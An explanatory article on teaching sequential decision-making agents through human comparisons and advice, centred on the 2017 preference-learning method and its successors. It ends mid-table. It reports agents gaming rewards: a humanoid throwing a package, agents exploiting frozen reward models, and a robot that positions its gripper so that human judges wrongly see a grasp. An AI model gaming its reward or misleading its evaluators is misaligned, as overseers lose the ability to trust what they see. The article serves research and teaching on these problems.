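# Learning from human preferences and advice in sequential decision-making

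## How people can teach an agent that acts step by step

Learning from human preferences and advice is a branch of machine learning in which people teach an agent by judging what it does, correcting it, or telling it what they want. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, or software that works through a long task on a computer. Each of these involves sequential decision-making, which means that the agent acts many times in a row, each action changes the situation it faces next, and a bad early choice may cause harm only much later.

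Engineers usually train agents that act step by step with reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns behaviour that earns larger totals. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that people still have to specify the task, mostly by writing a formula for the numbers or performing the task themselves. Both take skill that people may not have. The paper's analogy is a sports coach, who can improve an athlete whose performance the coach could never match. Feedback from people might help a learning agent in the same way.

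The goal of teaching machines through human advice is about as old as artificial intelligence. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) trace it to Alan Turing and John McCarthy. Turing suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine as they teach a child, by pointing things out and naming them. McCarthy gave an early description of an "Advice Taker" that could learn from what people told it.

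### A robot with a tray and a badge

A warehouse robot, for example, might carry trays of glass vials to a cold room. Its owners require it to carry the trays smoothly and to fetch a badge from the front desk before entering the cold room. Most people can tell a smooth carry from a jerky one on video, but few could write down what makes the difference, while the badge requirement can be written in one sentence.

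OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, defines the standard vocabulary. The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot is, how far the tray tilts, where the badge lies, and which doors are open. The robot usually gets only an *observation*, the part of the state that its cameras and joint sensors pick up. It then chooses an *action*, here a command to its motors, using a rule called its *policy*. A policy may specify a single action for each situation, or it may give each action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. Textbooks write s even when the agent has only an observation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of what the robot observed and did, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A short stretch of a trajectory is called a *segment* or *clip*.

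After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number r that a *reward function* computes from the state and the action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return.

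Many algorithms use three further quantities. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. The *action value* is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows that policy. The *advantage* of the action is its action value minus the state's value. If the robot approaches a corner with an expected return of 6, and braking would raise this to 8, braking has an advantage of 2. Zhang and colleagues sort methods for learning from praise and criticism partly by which of these quantities a trainer's "good" or "bad" represents.

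The usual mathematical model of sequential decision-making, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the latest state and action, and that the reward depends only on the present step. The order "badge first, cold room second" is a fact about history, so someone has to write it into the state, as an entry such as "has fetched the badge: yes or no". Without that entry, a robot with the badge in a closed drawer and a robot with no badge may have identical observations at the cold-room door. No policy or reward function that works from the present observation alone can treat them differently.

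### Why a hand-written reward is likely to go wrong

Suppose an engineer starts with the badge, since it looks like the simple part. The robot gets 10 for delivering the tray, loses 0.1 per step to discourage delay, and loses 5 if it enters the cold room without the badge. The direct route takes 40 steps and the route past the desk takes 100. Ignoring discounting, the proper trip returns 10 − 10 = 0 and the trip that skips the desk returns 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, so the robot learns to skip the desk. Raising the penalty to 7 fixes this until someone moves the desk and adds 20 steps to the route. The proper trip then returns −2, and the shortcut is better again at −1. If the engineer adds a bonus for picking up the badge instead, a robot that can also put the badge down may pick it up over and over. The engineer knew the rule exactly but still failed to encode it, because summing rewards lets the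 robot trade off a requirement against other rewards.

Smooth motion is harder to specify in a reward function. For a robot carrying vials on a tray, a penalty on acceleration discourages jolts but still permits a slow tilt that slides the vials off. Adding a penalty on tilt means choosing how much weight to give each penalty relative to the other and to the reward for delivery. If the penalties are weighted too heavily, the robot earns the most reward by standing still.

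Robotics researchers have met a very similar problem. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic difficulty much as above, as having to represent several competing aims with one number. In one task, a simulated humanoid was meant to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes and revises the reward code, produced a reward under which the humanoid delivered the package by throwing it. Across four whole-body tasks, the benchmark's hand-written rewards gave a success rate of 0.08 and an alignment score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vision-capable model scored alignment by watching videos and rating how well the behaviour matched the instruction, so small differences in alignment mean little. The researchers' own system, in which a model watches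 the trained robot and rewrites the reward accordingly, reached 0.42 and 0.70. Even that system went through a stage on the package task when the humanoid succeeded every time but leaned on the box with its torso, with an alignment score of 0.30.

A designer could reward the agent only for finishing the task and avoid all the intermediate terms, but the agent would then rarely receive any reward to learn from. On twelve tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues got a success rate of 0.17 with this kind of reward and 0.74 with detailed hand-written rewards.

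Better engineers would still sometimes design faulty rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 publications, most of them from leading venues, applied eight simple sanity checks, and found several common patterns of faulty reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating reward design, reports that language models now typically write better rewards than people do. But its human raters found that none of the tested methods consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the humanoid and care-robot tasks. In one simulated care task, a robot scored well on scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmarks' own rewards were also easy to game. A script that hopped facing backwards and another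 that rocked in place earned high rewards on tasks meant to teach a humanoid to walk and crawl.

### Six kinds of teaching

If the formula is so hard to write, people can teach the robot in other ways.

| Kind of teaching | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Steers the robot through a whole delivery by remote control |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | "The left one carries the tray better." |
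| Evaluative feedback | Grades what the agent has just done | Presses "bad" when the tray jolts |
| Corrective feedback | Names what the agent should have done instead | "You should have braked before that corner." |
| Suggested action | Names what to do next | "Turn left here." |
| General rule | States what holds throughout the task | "Never enter the cold room without the badge." |

Najar and Chetouani define advice as anything a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. They count comparisons as a form of evaluative feedback, so every row of the table except demonstration falls under advice.

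They then divide advice by how much it depends on the moment. *General advice* can be given before learning starts and contains everything the agent needs to use it. The badge rule and a step-by-step plan for the whole delivery are both general advice. The first working advice-taking system, a card-playing program, used general advice that its teachers wrote as concepts, rules and rules of thumb, all expressed in the programming language LISP. *Contextual advice* depends on the state in which the teacher gives it. For example, "Turn left" may be right at one junction but wrong at the next. Najar and Chetouani call contextual advice guidance when it concerns the next action and feedback when it concerns a past one. The teacher can also comment on recordings, as long as each remark is tied to a particular moment.

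Contextual advice can be brief because the situation supplies part of the message, but the agent has to infer that part. If a trainer presses "bad" as the robot rolls into the cold room, the complaint may be about the missing badge, the robot's speed or the tilt of the tray, and the robot can't tell which from one button press. "You should have gone to the desk first" is more informative, but it doesn't specify whether the robot must go there every time or only today. The general rule about badges and the cold room does, but to follow it the robot must connect the words "badge" and "cold room" with something in its camera images, a link known as *grounding*. Designers can program this link by hand, which takes expertise for every new task, or have the system learn it.

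Najar and Chetouani distinguish four things that a learner can change once it has interpreted a piece of advice: the reward, the estimated values, the policy, and the single decision at hand. For example, "turn left" could override one motor command and have no later effect, or it could add a bonus to the reward for turning left at that junction.

The signals also differ in what they describe. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a grade or a correction as feedback about an instance, meaning a particular piece of behaviour, and descriptive feedback as feedback about a feature, such as the position of a joint. The six types in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) include "descriptive preferences", in which a person compares descriptions. For the tray, one might be "less tilt is better than more", which applies to more behaviour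 than a comparison of two clips would.

### What people know and what they can say

The tray and the badge differ in the kind of knowledge behind them. *Explicit knowledge* is what a person can state, such as a rule, a definition or a required order of steps. *Tacit knowledge* is what a person can use or recognise in action but cannot put fully into words. The second term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and AI researchers still quote his remark in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began with skills. A cyclist can keep upright without being able to explain how, or even while believing a false explanation. Similarly, we recognise a friend at a glance, even though almost any description of the friend's face would fit millions of other people. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a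 file of 550 facial features, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

People do teach skills partly in words, but Polanyi argued that the words succeed only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow them, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. A robot told to "carry it smoothly" must likewise work out what the teacher could not say by trying to follow the instruction.

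The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Polanyi accepted that studies of motion can make some elements of a skill explicit, and an engineer can measure acceleration and tilt. But he also held that every explicit statement depends on a tacit understanding of its words, which for a robot is the grounding problem again.

People also don't recognise good behaviour equally well in every case. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports ratings that two of its authors gave to videos of trained agents. Their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the agent had done the task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. On the humanoid clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. On the care tasks, they were highly confident in only 47 per cent of naturalness ratings. The figures are rough because there were only two raters,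 but people seem to judge behaviour best when it is plainly bad.

### Where researchers disagree

Nearly everyone in the field accepts that people should not have to write the whole reward by hand, but they disagree about what people should provide instead. Some hold that comparisons are enough. In their view, if people compare enough pairs of clips, as in the 2017 method of Paul Christiano and co-authors, the learned reward will come to reflect whatever they care about. Others prefer judgements of single actions, which show more precisely where the agent went right or wrong. Advocates of formal rules, among them Subbarao Kambhampati in a column for Communications of the ACM, want machines to accept directly whatever people can already state. Another group wants people to be able to state it in plain language, so that they need not learn a notation. Still others would keep the comparisons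 and ratings but ask people to add their reasons.

Three questions divide them:

1. What can comparisons convey in principle? A preference for one clip over another is evidence about the whole clip, and it is unclear whether any number of such answers can pin down a rule like the one about the badge.

2. Do people compare behaviour as the algorithms assume? An algorithm needs some model of how a person arrives at an answer. A common one is that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the larger sum. Someone watching the robot might instead judge whether it is heading the right way.

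3. What does each kind of teaching cost people? Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the information a signal carries and the effort it demands. Picking a clip may take seconds and say little, whereas a formal rule may say a great deal and need an expert to write it.

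## Learning a reward from comparisons: the 2017 method and its results

The best-known demonstration that comparisons can teach an agent is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm used the network's output as its reward. The people never wrote a reward formula or performed the task. Much the same procedure now trains chatbots, with pairs of written answers in place of clips. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents this procedure as the standard pipeline for learning from human feedback.

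### Why ask for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that people can neither write a reward for nor demonstrate. Hardly anyone could steer a robot with many joints and a non-human body through a backflip, but most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, and comparisons require only that ability.

They also wanted people without technical training to be able to teach an agent with little effort. The main obstacle was labour, because a deep reinforcement learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. Instead, people judge a small sample of the behaviour, and a reward model trained on their judgements scores the rest. The agent can then train for as long as it needs to without anyone watching.

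Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots. Someone may score a jerky carry 4 out of 10 and an equally jerky one 6 an hour later, but can probably still tell which of two carries is worse.

### Earlier work on learning from rankings

The 2017 paper acknowledges that its basic approach was not new. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had already tested it in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. They were motivated by swarm robotics, where a designer wants a certain behavior from the swarm as a whole but doesn't know what to reward in a single robot.

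A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of judgements to a couple of dozen. The robot performs a whole run, the expert decides whether it beats the best run so far, and the program updates its formula for scoring runs. The score is a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spends in each kind of situation, as its sensors and motors register it, so the order of the situations doesn't affect the score. On two small problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment, the program needed about 15 rankings to match a method that learns from an expert's demonstration. A fixed rule supplied the rankings in these tests, so they don't show how well the method works with real people.

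In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare short snippets that begin from the same state instead of whole runs. They noted that the expert "need not share a language with the agent" and only has to recognise a better performance. Much of their work was on choosing informative questions. When the task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, their best selection rule did as well with 50 queries as random choice did with more than 500. When it was to balance a bicycle, the choice of questions made little difference. Their expert was also simulated.

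Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, ordered the ways of teaching an agent by how much expertise they demand. Attaching a reward to every state demands the most, followed by demonstrating the task, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. They also saw weaknesses in both 2012 methods. Long runs make ranking errors more likely, and the snippet method assumes someone already knows which starting states are worth looking at. By 2017 the field was large enough for Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) to publish a survey.

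Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but dropped the shared starting state, so a person might have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one lying on its back. They replaced the weighted sums of features with a neural network, and moved from problems with about four degrees of freedom to simulated bodies with dozens and to Atari games that the agent sees as images. Non-experts answered most of the questions. The team collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time, because clips are much quicker to judge than whole runs. TAMER, an older system, also learns a reward function, but from ratings people give while they watch the agent. Christiano and colleagues note that its developers had applied it to tasks an agent can learn orders of magnitude faster.

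### Acting, asking and fitting

The method runs three processes at the same time.

1. *Acting.* The agent acts in its environment, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. *Asking.* The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
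3. *Fitting.* The reward model trains on all the answers in its database and passes its new parameters back to the acting process.

The three processes run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had worked before with changing rewards. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. They also tuned TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions varied, because an agent that keeps repeating the same behaviour may never try the one that an updated reward model scores highly.

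The database stores each answer as the two clips plus a pair of weights, μ₁ and μ₂. If the person prefers clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person rates the clips equally good, both weights are ½. If the person can't compare the clips, the system discards the pair.

### From a choice to a reward

A choice between two clips contains no numbers, so the method needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Write r̂ for the reward that the model predicts at one step, and R₁ and R₂ for the sums of r̂ over clip 1 and clip 2. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

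P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so only the difference between the sums matters. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. The model is still commonly used to model human judgements of chatbot answers, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

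If the reward model gives a clip of a smooth carry a total reward of 3 and a clip of a jerky carry a total of 1, the difference is 2, and the predicted probability that a person chooses the smooth clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. People answering at random choose the smooth clip half the time, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.843.

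Training then makes the recorded answers as probable as possible under the model. The *cross-entropy loss* for one pair is

−[μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)],

and the total loss is the sum over the database. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.843 = 0.17 if the person picks the smooth carry and −ln 0.157 = 1.85 if the person picks the jerky one. A tie costs the average of the two, 1.01. Training changes the network's parameters to bring the total down, which raises the predicted reward of clips that people choose and lowers that of clips they reject.

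The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is nearly certain. If two sums differ by 10, the plain formula gives the weaker clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of being chosen, and a single careless keypress in its favour adds 10 to the loss. With the allowance, that chance is at least 5 per cent, so one answer can never add more than 3.0 to the loss. This fits people better because they sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious.

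The person's answer doesn't show which moment of the clip decided it. Under the plain formula, training pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip equally, and pushes down that of every step in the other clip equally hard. The size of the push is the probability the model had given to the opposite answer, so it is 0.119 if the person picks the smooth carry and 0.881 if the person picks the jerky one. A single comparison therefore credits the irrelevant steps along with the one that mattered. Over many comparisons, the pushes on irrelevant steps roughly cancel out, because those steps appear in both chosen and rejected clips.

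Comparisons also can't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 1 to the predicted reward at every step of two 25-step clips would raise their totals from 3 and 1 to 28 and 26 without changing the predicted choice between them. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescale them to a constant standard deviation, which was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Rescaling doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects how well the learning algorithm works.

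An arbitrary reward level can cause trouble if episodes vary in length. In the usual versions of the robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If the average reward per step is positive, the agent can collect more reward just by staying on its feet, even if no human asked for that. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings because they reveal information about the task, and replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

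### Which clips to ask about, and when

The system trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. Each sample is as large as the database but drawn with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The system holds out about 37 per cent of the data from each model for validation. If a model predicts its training answers much better than its validation answers, the system penalises large parameters more heavily. The agent's reward is the average of the three models' outputs, each normalised separately.

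The system also uses the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each model predict which clip will win, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models put the chance that clip 1 wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a person's answer should show which of them is wrong. If all three put it at 0.5, the system is less likely to ask about that pair because the predictions are the same.

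This part of the design has not worked well. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and report that on some tasks it did worse than asking about random pairs. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, rebuilt the method with a different learning algorithm and added human demonstrations. They returned to random pairs because the three-model version gave no improvement and slowed training.

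The method asks for comparisons less often as training goes on. For the robots, the first quarter of the comparisons show an untrained agent moving at random. After that, the rate of questions falls in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of steps so far, so it halves after 2 million steps and reaches a quarter after 6 million. The Atari schedule starts with 500 comparisons of random play, and then the rate falls more slowly, reaching about 9 per cent of its initial value at 50 million frames. Early answers give the agent a sensible goal, and later ones cover situations that only a more skilled agent reaches. For Atari, the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips of clumsy play don't outweigh new ones.

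### Results on robots and Atari games

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it to score the results. They compared three training signals: human answers, answers from a *simulated teacher* (a program that always picks the clip with more true reward), and the true reward. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens so that an agent could not learn to read it.

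| Task | Human comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, except an author on two tasks |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors |
| Backflip | 900 | Authors |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Authors |
| Keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | Authors |

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole to making the four-legged Ant walk. With 700 answers from the simulated teacher, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their learning was less stable. With 1,400 answers they did slightly better than those agents, which surprised Christiano and colleagues. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from, since it tends to credit any behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. In the conference version, they add that a change in the scale of the rewards, or the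 entropy bonus, might also explain the advantage.

Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they were considerably more useful. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that this helped it learn to walk. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but that simple, hand-written bonus helped less.

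The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, an agent trained with 3,300 simulated answers matched or came close to one trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent eventually reached a similar level but learned more slowly, and on Breakout and Space Invaders it improved substantially but never matched the agent trained on the true reward. Human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this gap may be due to human mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, or the uneven speed at which contractors answer, which concentrates labels in some parts of the agent's training and leaves few in others.

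Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, was the clearest failure. With human teaching, the agent never got past the first level. The paper attributes this to the clips, which can be confusing when they last under two seconds. Ibarz and colleagues later found some support for this explanation. Over 25 steps, the length of a clip, the reward their model learned from people didn't capture fine distinctions such as whether the character had covered one block or two, but it tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), an account of the project by the DeepMind members of the team, lists Breakout next to Qbert as a game where the method failed altogether, which is harsher than the original paper's description of Breakout.

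On Enduro, a racing game, the agent learned better from human feedback than from the true reward. The score rises only when the agent overtakes a car, which rarely happens when it steers at random. The human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking, so the agent got useful feedback long before it first passed a car.

That kind of help doesn't always work. Ibarz and colleagues had contractors teach nine Atari games and found that human answers beat simulated ones only on BeamRider. Human answers were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which rewards are rare. The judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then rewarded that movement every time, so the agent got stuck repeating it. The badge-collecting robot, which could earn its bonus over and over, has the same problem.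 People can improve on a hand-written reward when they judge progress, as in Ant and Enduro, but on this evidence the benefit depends heavily on the game.

The results with human teachers are weak evidence. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the simulated-teacher curves average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results often vary a lot between runs, so small differences between human and simulated teachers may be noise. One of the authors gave the answers for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. On a third, Hopper, one contractor deviated from the labelling schedule and the agent's progress was irregular. The simulated-teacher results are more reliable, but they apply to a teacher who never makes mistakes and whose preferences fit the method's assumption exactly.

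### Teaching behaviour that nobody had written a reward for

The method is meant for tasks without a known reward, although tasks with one make its performance easier to measure. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach three behaviours that had no known reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do consecutive backflips, landing upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, the agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each episode, but changes of background confused it.

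The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this result with a hand-written reward. The researchers spent two hours writing one, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor with separate weights for height, joint movement and backward drift. The robot trained on it did flip, but they judged it much less elegant than the one trained on comparisons. They were judging their own work, and on a single behaviour, but their argument should hold in a case like this, because a good backflip is easy to recognise and the weights in that formula are hard to guess.

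People saw only a small part of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues put the share people saw at about 0.1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the backflip, the share was roughly 1 per cent, measured by length of video. A person compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which come to 45 minutes, and OpenAI reports about 70 hours of simulated experience.

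Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 answers take about five hours and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing to train the agent. They conclude that further savings in human labour were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost nearly as much as the labour. This conclusion applies to games and simulated robots that anyone can judge at a glance. Leike and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the method would need fewer comparisons before it could handle real-world problems. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) similarly said that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback and might cost a lot.

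### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the agents with a simulated teacher. The most damaging change was collecting all the teacher's answers at the start instead of throughout training. With this change, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

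The rallies arose because the reward model had learned from early clips, in which the agent played like a beginner. Such clips teach the model only the part of the true reward that matters at that level. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no clip has covered, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Leike and colleagues point out that these predictions may be too high, which draws the agent towards behaviour that nobody wanted. If people are still comparing clips, they see the rallies and can rate them lower.

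Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly on Atari by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. No game improved significantly, and three became much worse, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In those three, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agents exploited flaws in the model. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the model was frozen; it was temporary when a teacher kept giving feedback. A learned reward therefore seems safe to optimise only near behaviour that people have recently judged, so they need to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it learns.

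Continued feedback does not help if the people judging the behavior can't see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The judges approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

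On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried replacing the clips with single frames. Performance dropped sharply, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips helped the agent learn more per clip but less per frame, so the best length was somewhere in between. People needed some time to understand any clip, however short, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew steadily with the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this growth had begun.

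The researchers also tested comparisons against scores, using a simulated teacher that gave the exact total reward of each clip. Although a total contains more information than a choice, agents on the robot tasks learned much better from choices. Rewards on those tasks vary enormously in size, so a network that has to predict exact totals faces a harder problem than necessary. On Atari, where the researchers had already limited all rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of answer was consistently better. The simulated teacher always scores consistently, so this test leaves out the main reason for preferring comparisons, which is that people give inconsistent scores.

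### How written instructions reached the agent

Before they started, the contractors who judged the clips received a one- or two-sentence description of the task, which the agent never saw, and general guidance on how to answer. For Ant, they were to prefer the robot that was standing upright or, failing that, the one whose centre was higher. If both robots were upright, or neither was, they were to prefer the one moving faster to the right. Contractors judging Atari games also had to play each game for five minutes first so that they could understand the clips.

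An instruction of this kind is explicit knowledge, and on Ant it seems to have reached the agent. Contractors had a written instruction that the robot should stand upright, and they applied it in their choices. The reward model learned a pattern from those choices, and the agent learned to walk better than it did with a simulated teacher. Similarly, in Enduro, judges had written guidance that overtaking and being overtaken were both bad, and the agent ended up driving alongside other cars.

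So comparisons can convey at least some knowledge that people are able to state, but they do it slowly. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour, all spent conveying a couple of sentences that the researchers had already written down. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work. The contractors did add something to those sentences by deciding, clip after clip, what counted as upright for a four-legged body that was toppling or half-risen. The engineers' own attempt to put uprightness into the reward had been less useful. The Ant result comes from a single run, though, and the 2017 paper says only that the instruction was "apparently" the cause.

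Some of the judges' instructions were more complicated than "stand upright". In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep its tip near a target, and judges were told that staying at a middling distance throughout was better than being near for part of the time and far for the rest. A sum of rewards can express this if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With a penalty equal to the distance squared, an arm that spends one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 loses 4, while an arm that spends both at distance 1 loses 2. A reward model could learn such a penalty from the judges' choices without anyone writing the formula.

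Uprightness and distance are easy cases because a single frame shows them. The badge rule depends on what the robot did earlier, which the 2017 set-up deliberately left out. Judges of the Atari clips were told not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation and to judge only what happened in the clip. The clips lasted 1.7 seconds, and the reward model for those games looked at only four consecutive observations at a time. If the warehouse robot had learned this way, a judge watching it roll into the cold room would usually not have known whether it had stopped at the front desk. These choices were meant to keep labelling cheap and simple. Christiano and colleagues mention that a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, could base the reward on the whole history.

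People also can't teach a rule through comparisons until the agent happens to follow it. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents taught only by comparisons made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that demand long exploration, because random play never produced anything worth choosing. Likewise, if the warehouse robot never fetches the badge, its owners can't express that requirement however many comparisons they make. Ibarz and colleagues got round this by giving the agents demonstrations first. Leike and colleagues suggested that future work could instead let people give feedback in natural language.

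## Later methods that learn from comparisons

The 2017 method needed hundreds or thousands of answers, used each batch of experience only once, and made no progress in games where random play never produced anything good. Later researchers worked on these weaknesses one at a time and applied the method to language models. An agent that trains long enough on a learned reward still tends to exploit the reward's errors, and this problem has been harder to remove.

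### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues (2018) made progress in the hard exploration games by first having the agent imitate an expert game tester, who played a few episodes of each game. The agent learned to value the tester's action above every alternative by a fixed margin, and it kept the tester's play in memory for the rest of training. It then improved using a reward learned from comparisons.

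The demonstrations also provided comparisons that nobody had to judge. In some experiments, the program paired early clips of the agent with random clips of the tester and recorded the tester's clip as the better one. This added 1,000 comparisons to the 500 ordinary answers.

Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, and even a fifth of them, usually a single episode, helped a lot. But the agent also picked up the tester's weaknesses. Demonstrations lowered the results on Enduro, which the tester played rather poorly. On Breakout, the comparisons that needed no human labelling hurt performance because the tester never tunnelled the ball behind the wall, which is the best strategy in that game.

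### Reusing old experience

The 2017 learning algorithms were *on-policy*, meaning that they learn only from what the current policy has just done. *Off-policy* algorithms store every step in memory and learn from it many times, so they need far less experience. But each step is stored with the reward predicted when the agent took it, so once the reward model changes, the memory contains rewards from many versions of the model.

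*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recomputing the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. It also lets the agent explore by itself before anyone answers a question. The agent's reward during this phase is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and a near neighbour in memory, so unfamiliar states earn more reward. The first clips people see then show varied behaviour instead of random twitching.

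PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher to match an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method received up to 2,100 answers but performed worse than the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 of their own comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. The two backflip experiments weren't a controlled comparison, and people who designed the algorithm are probably better teachers than most.

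In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's reward reached the maximum score using only one leg, but after 200 human comparisons it walked on both legs.

### From clips to chatbot answers

Ziegler and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to language models in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to summarize text in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to train them to follow instructions in 2022. The vocabulary of sequential decisions also applies to language models.

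| Term | Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of the joints | The prompt and the text so far |
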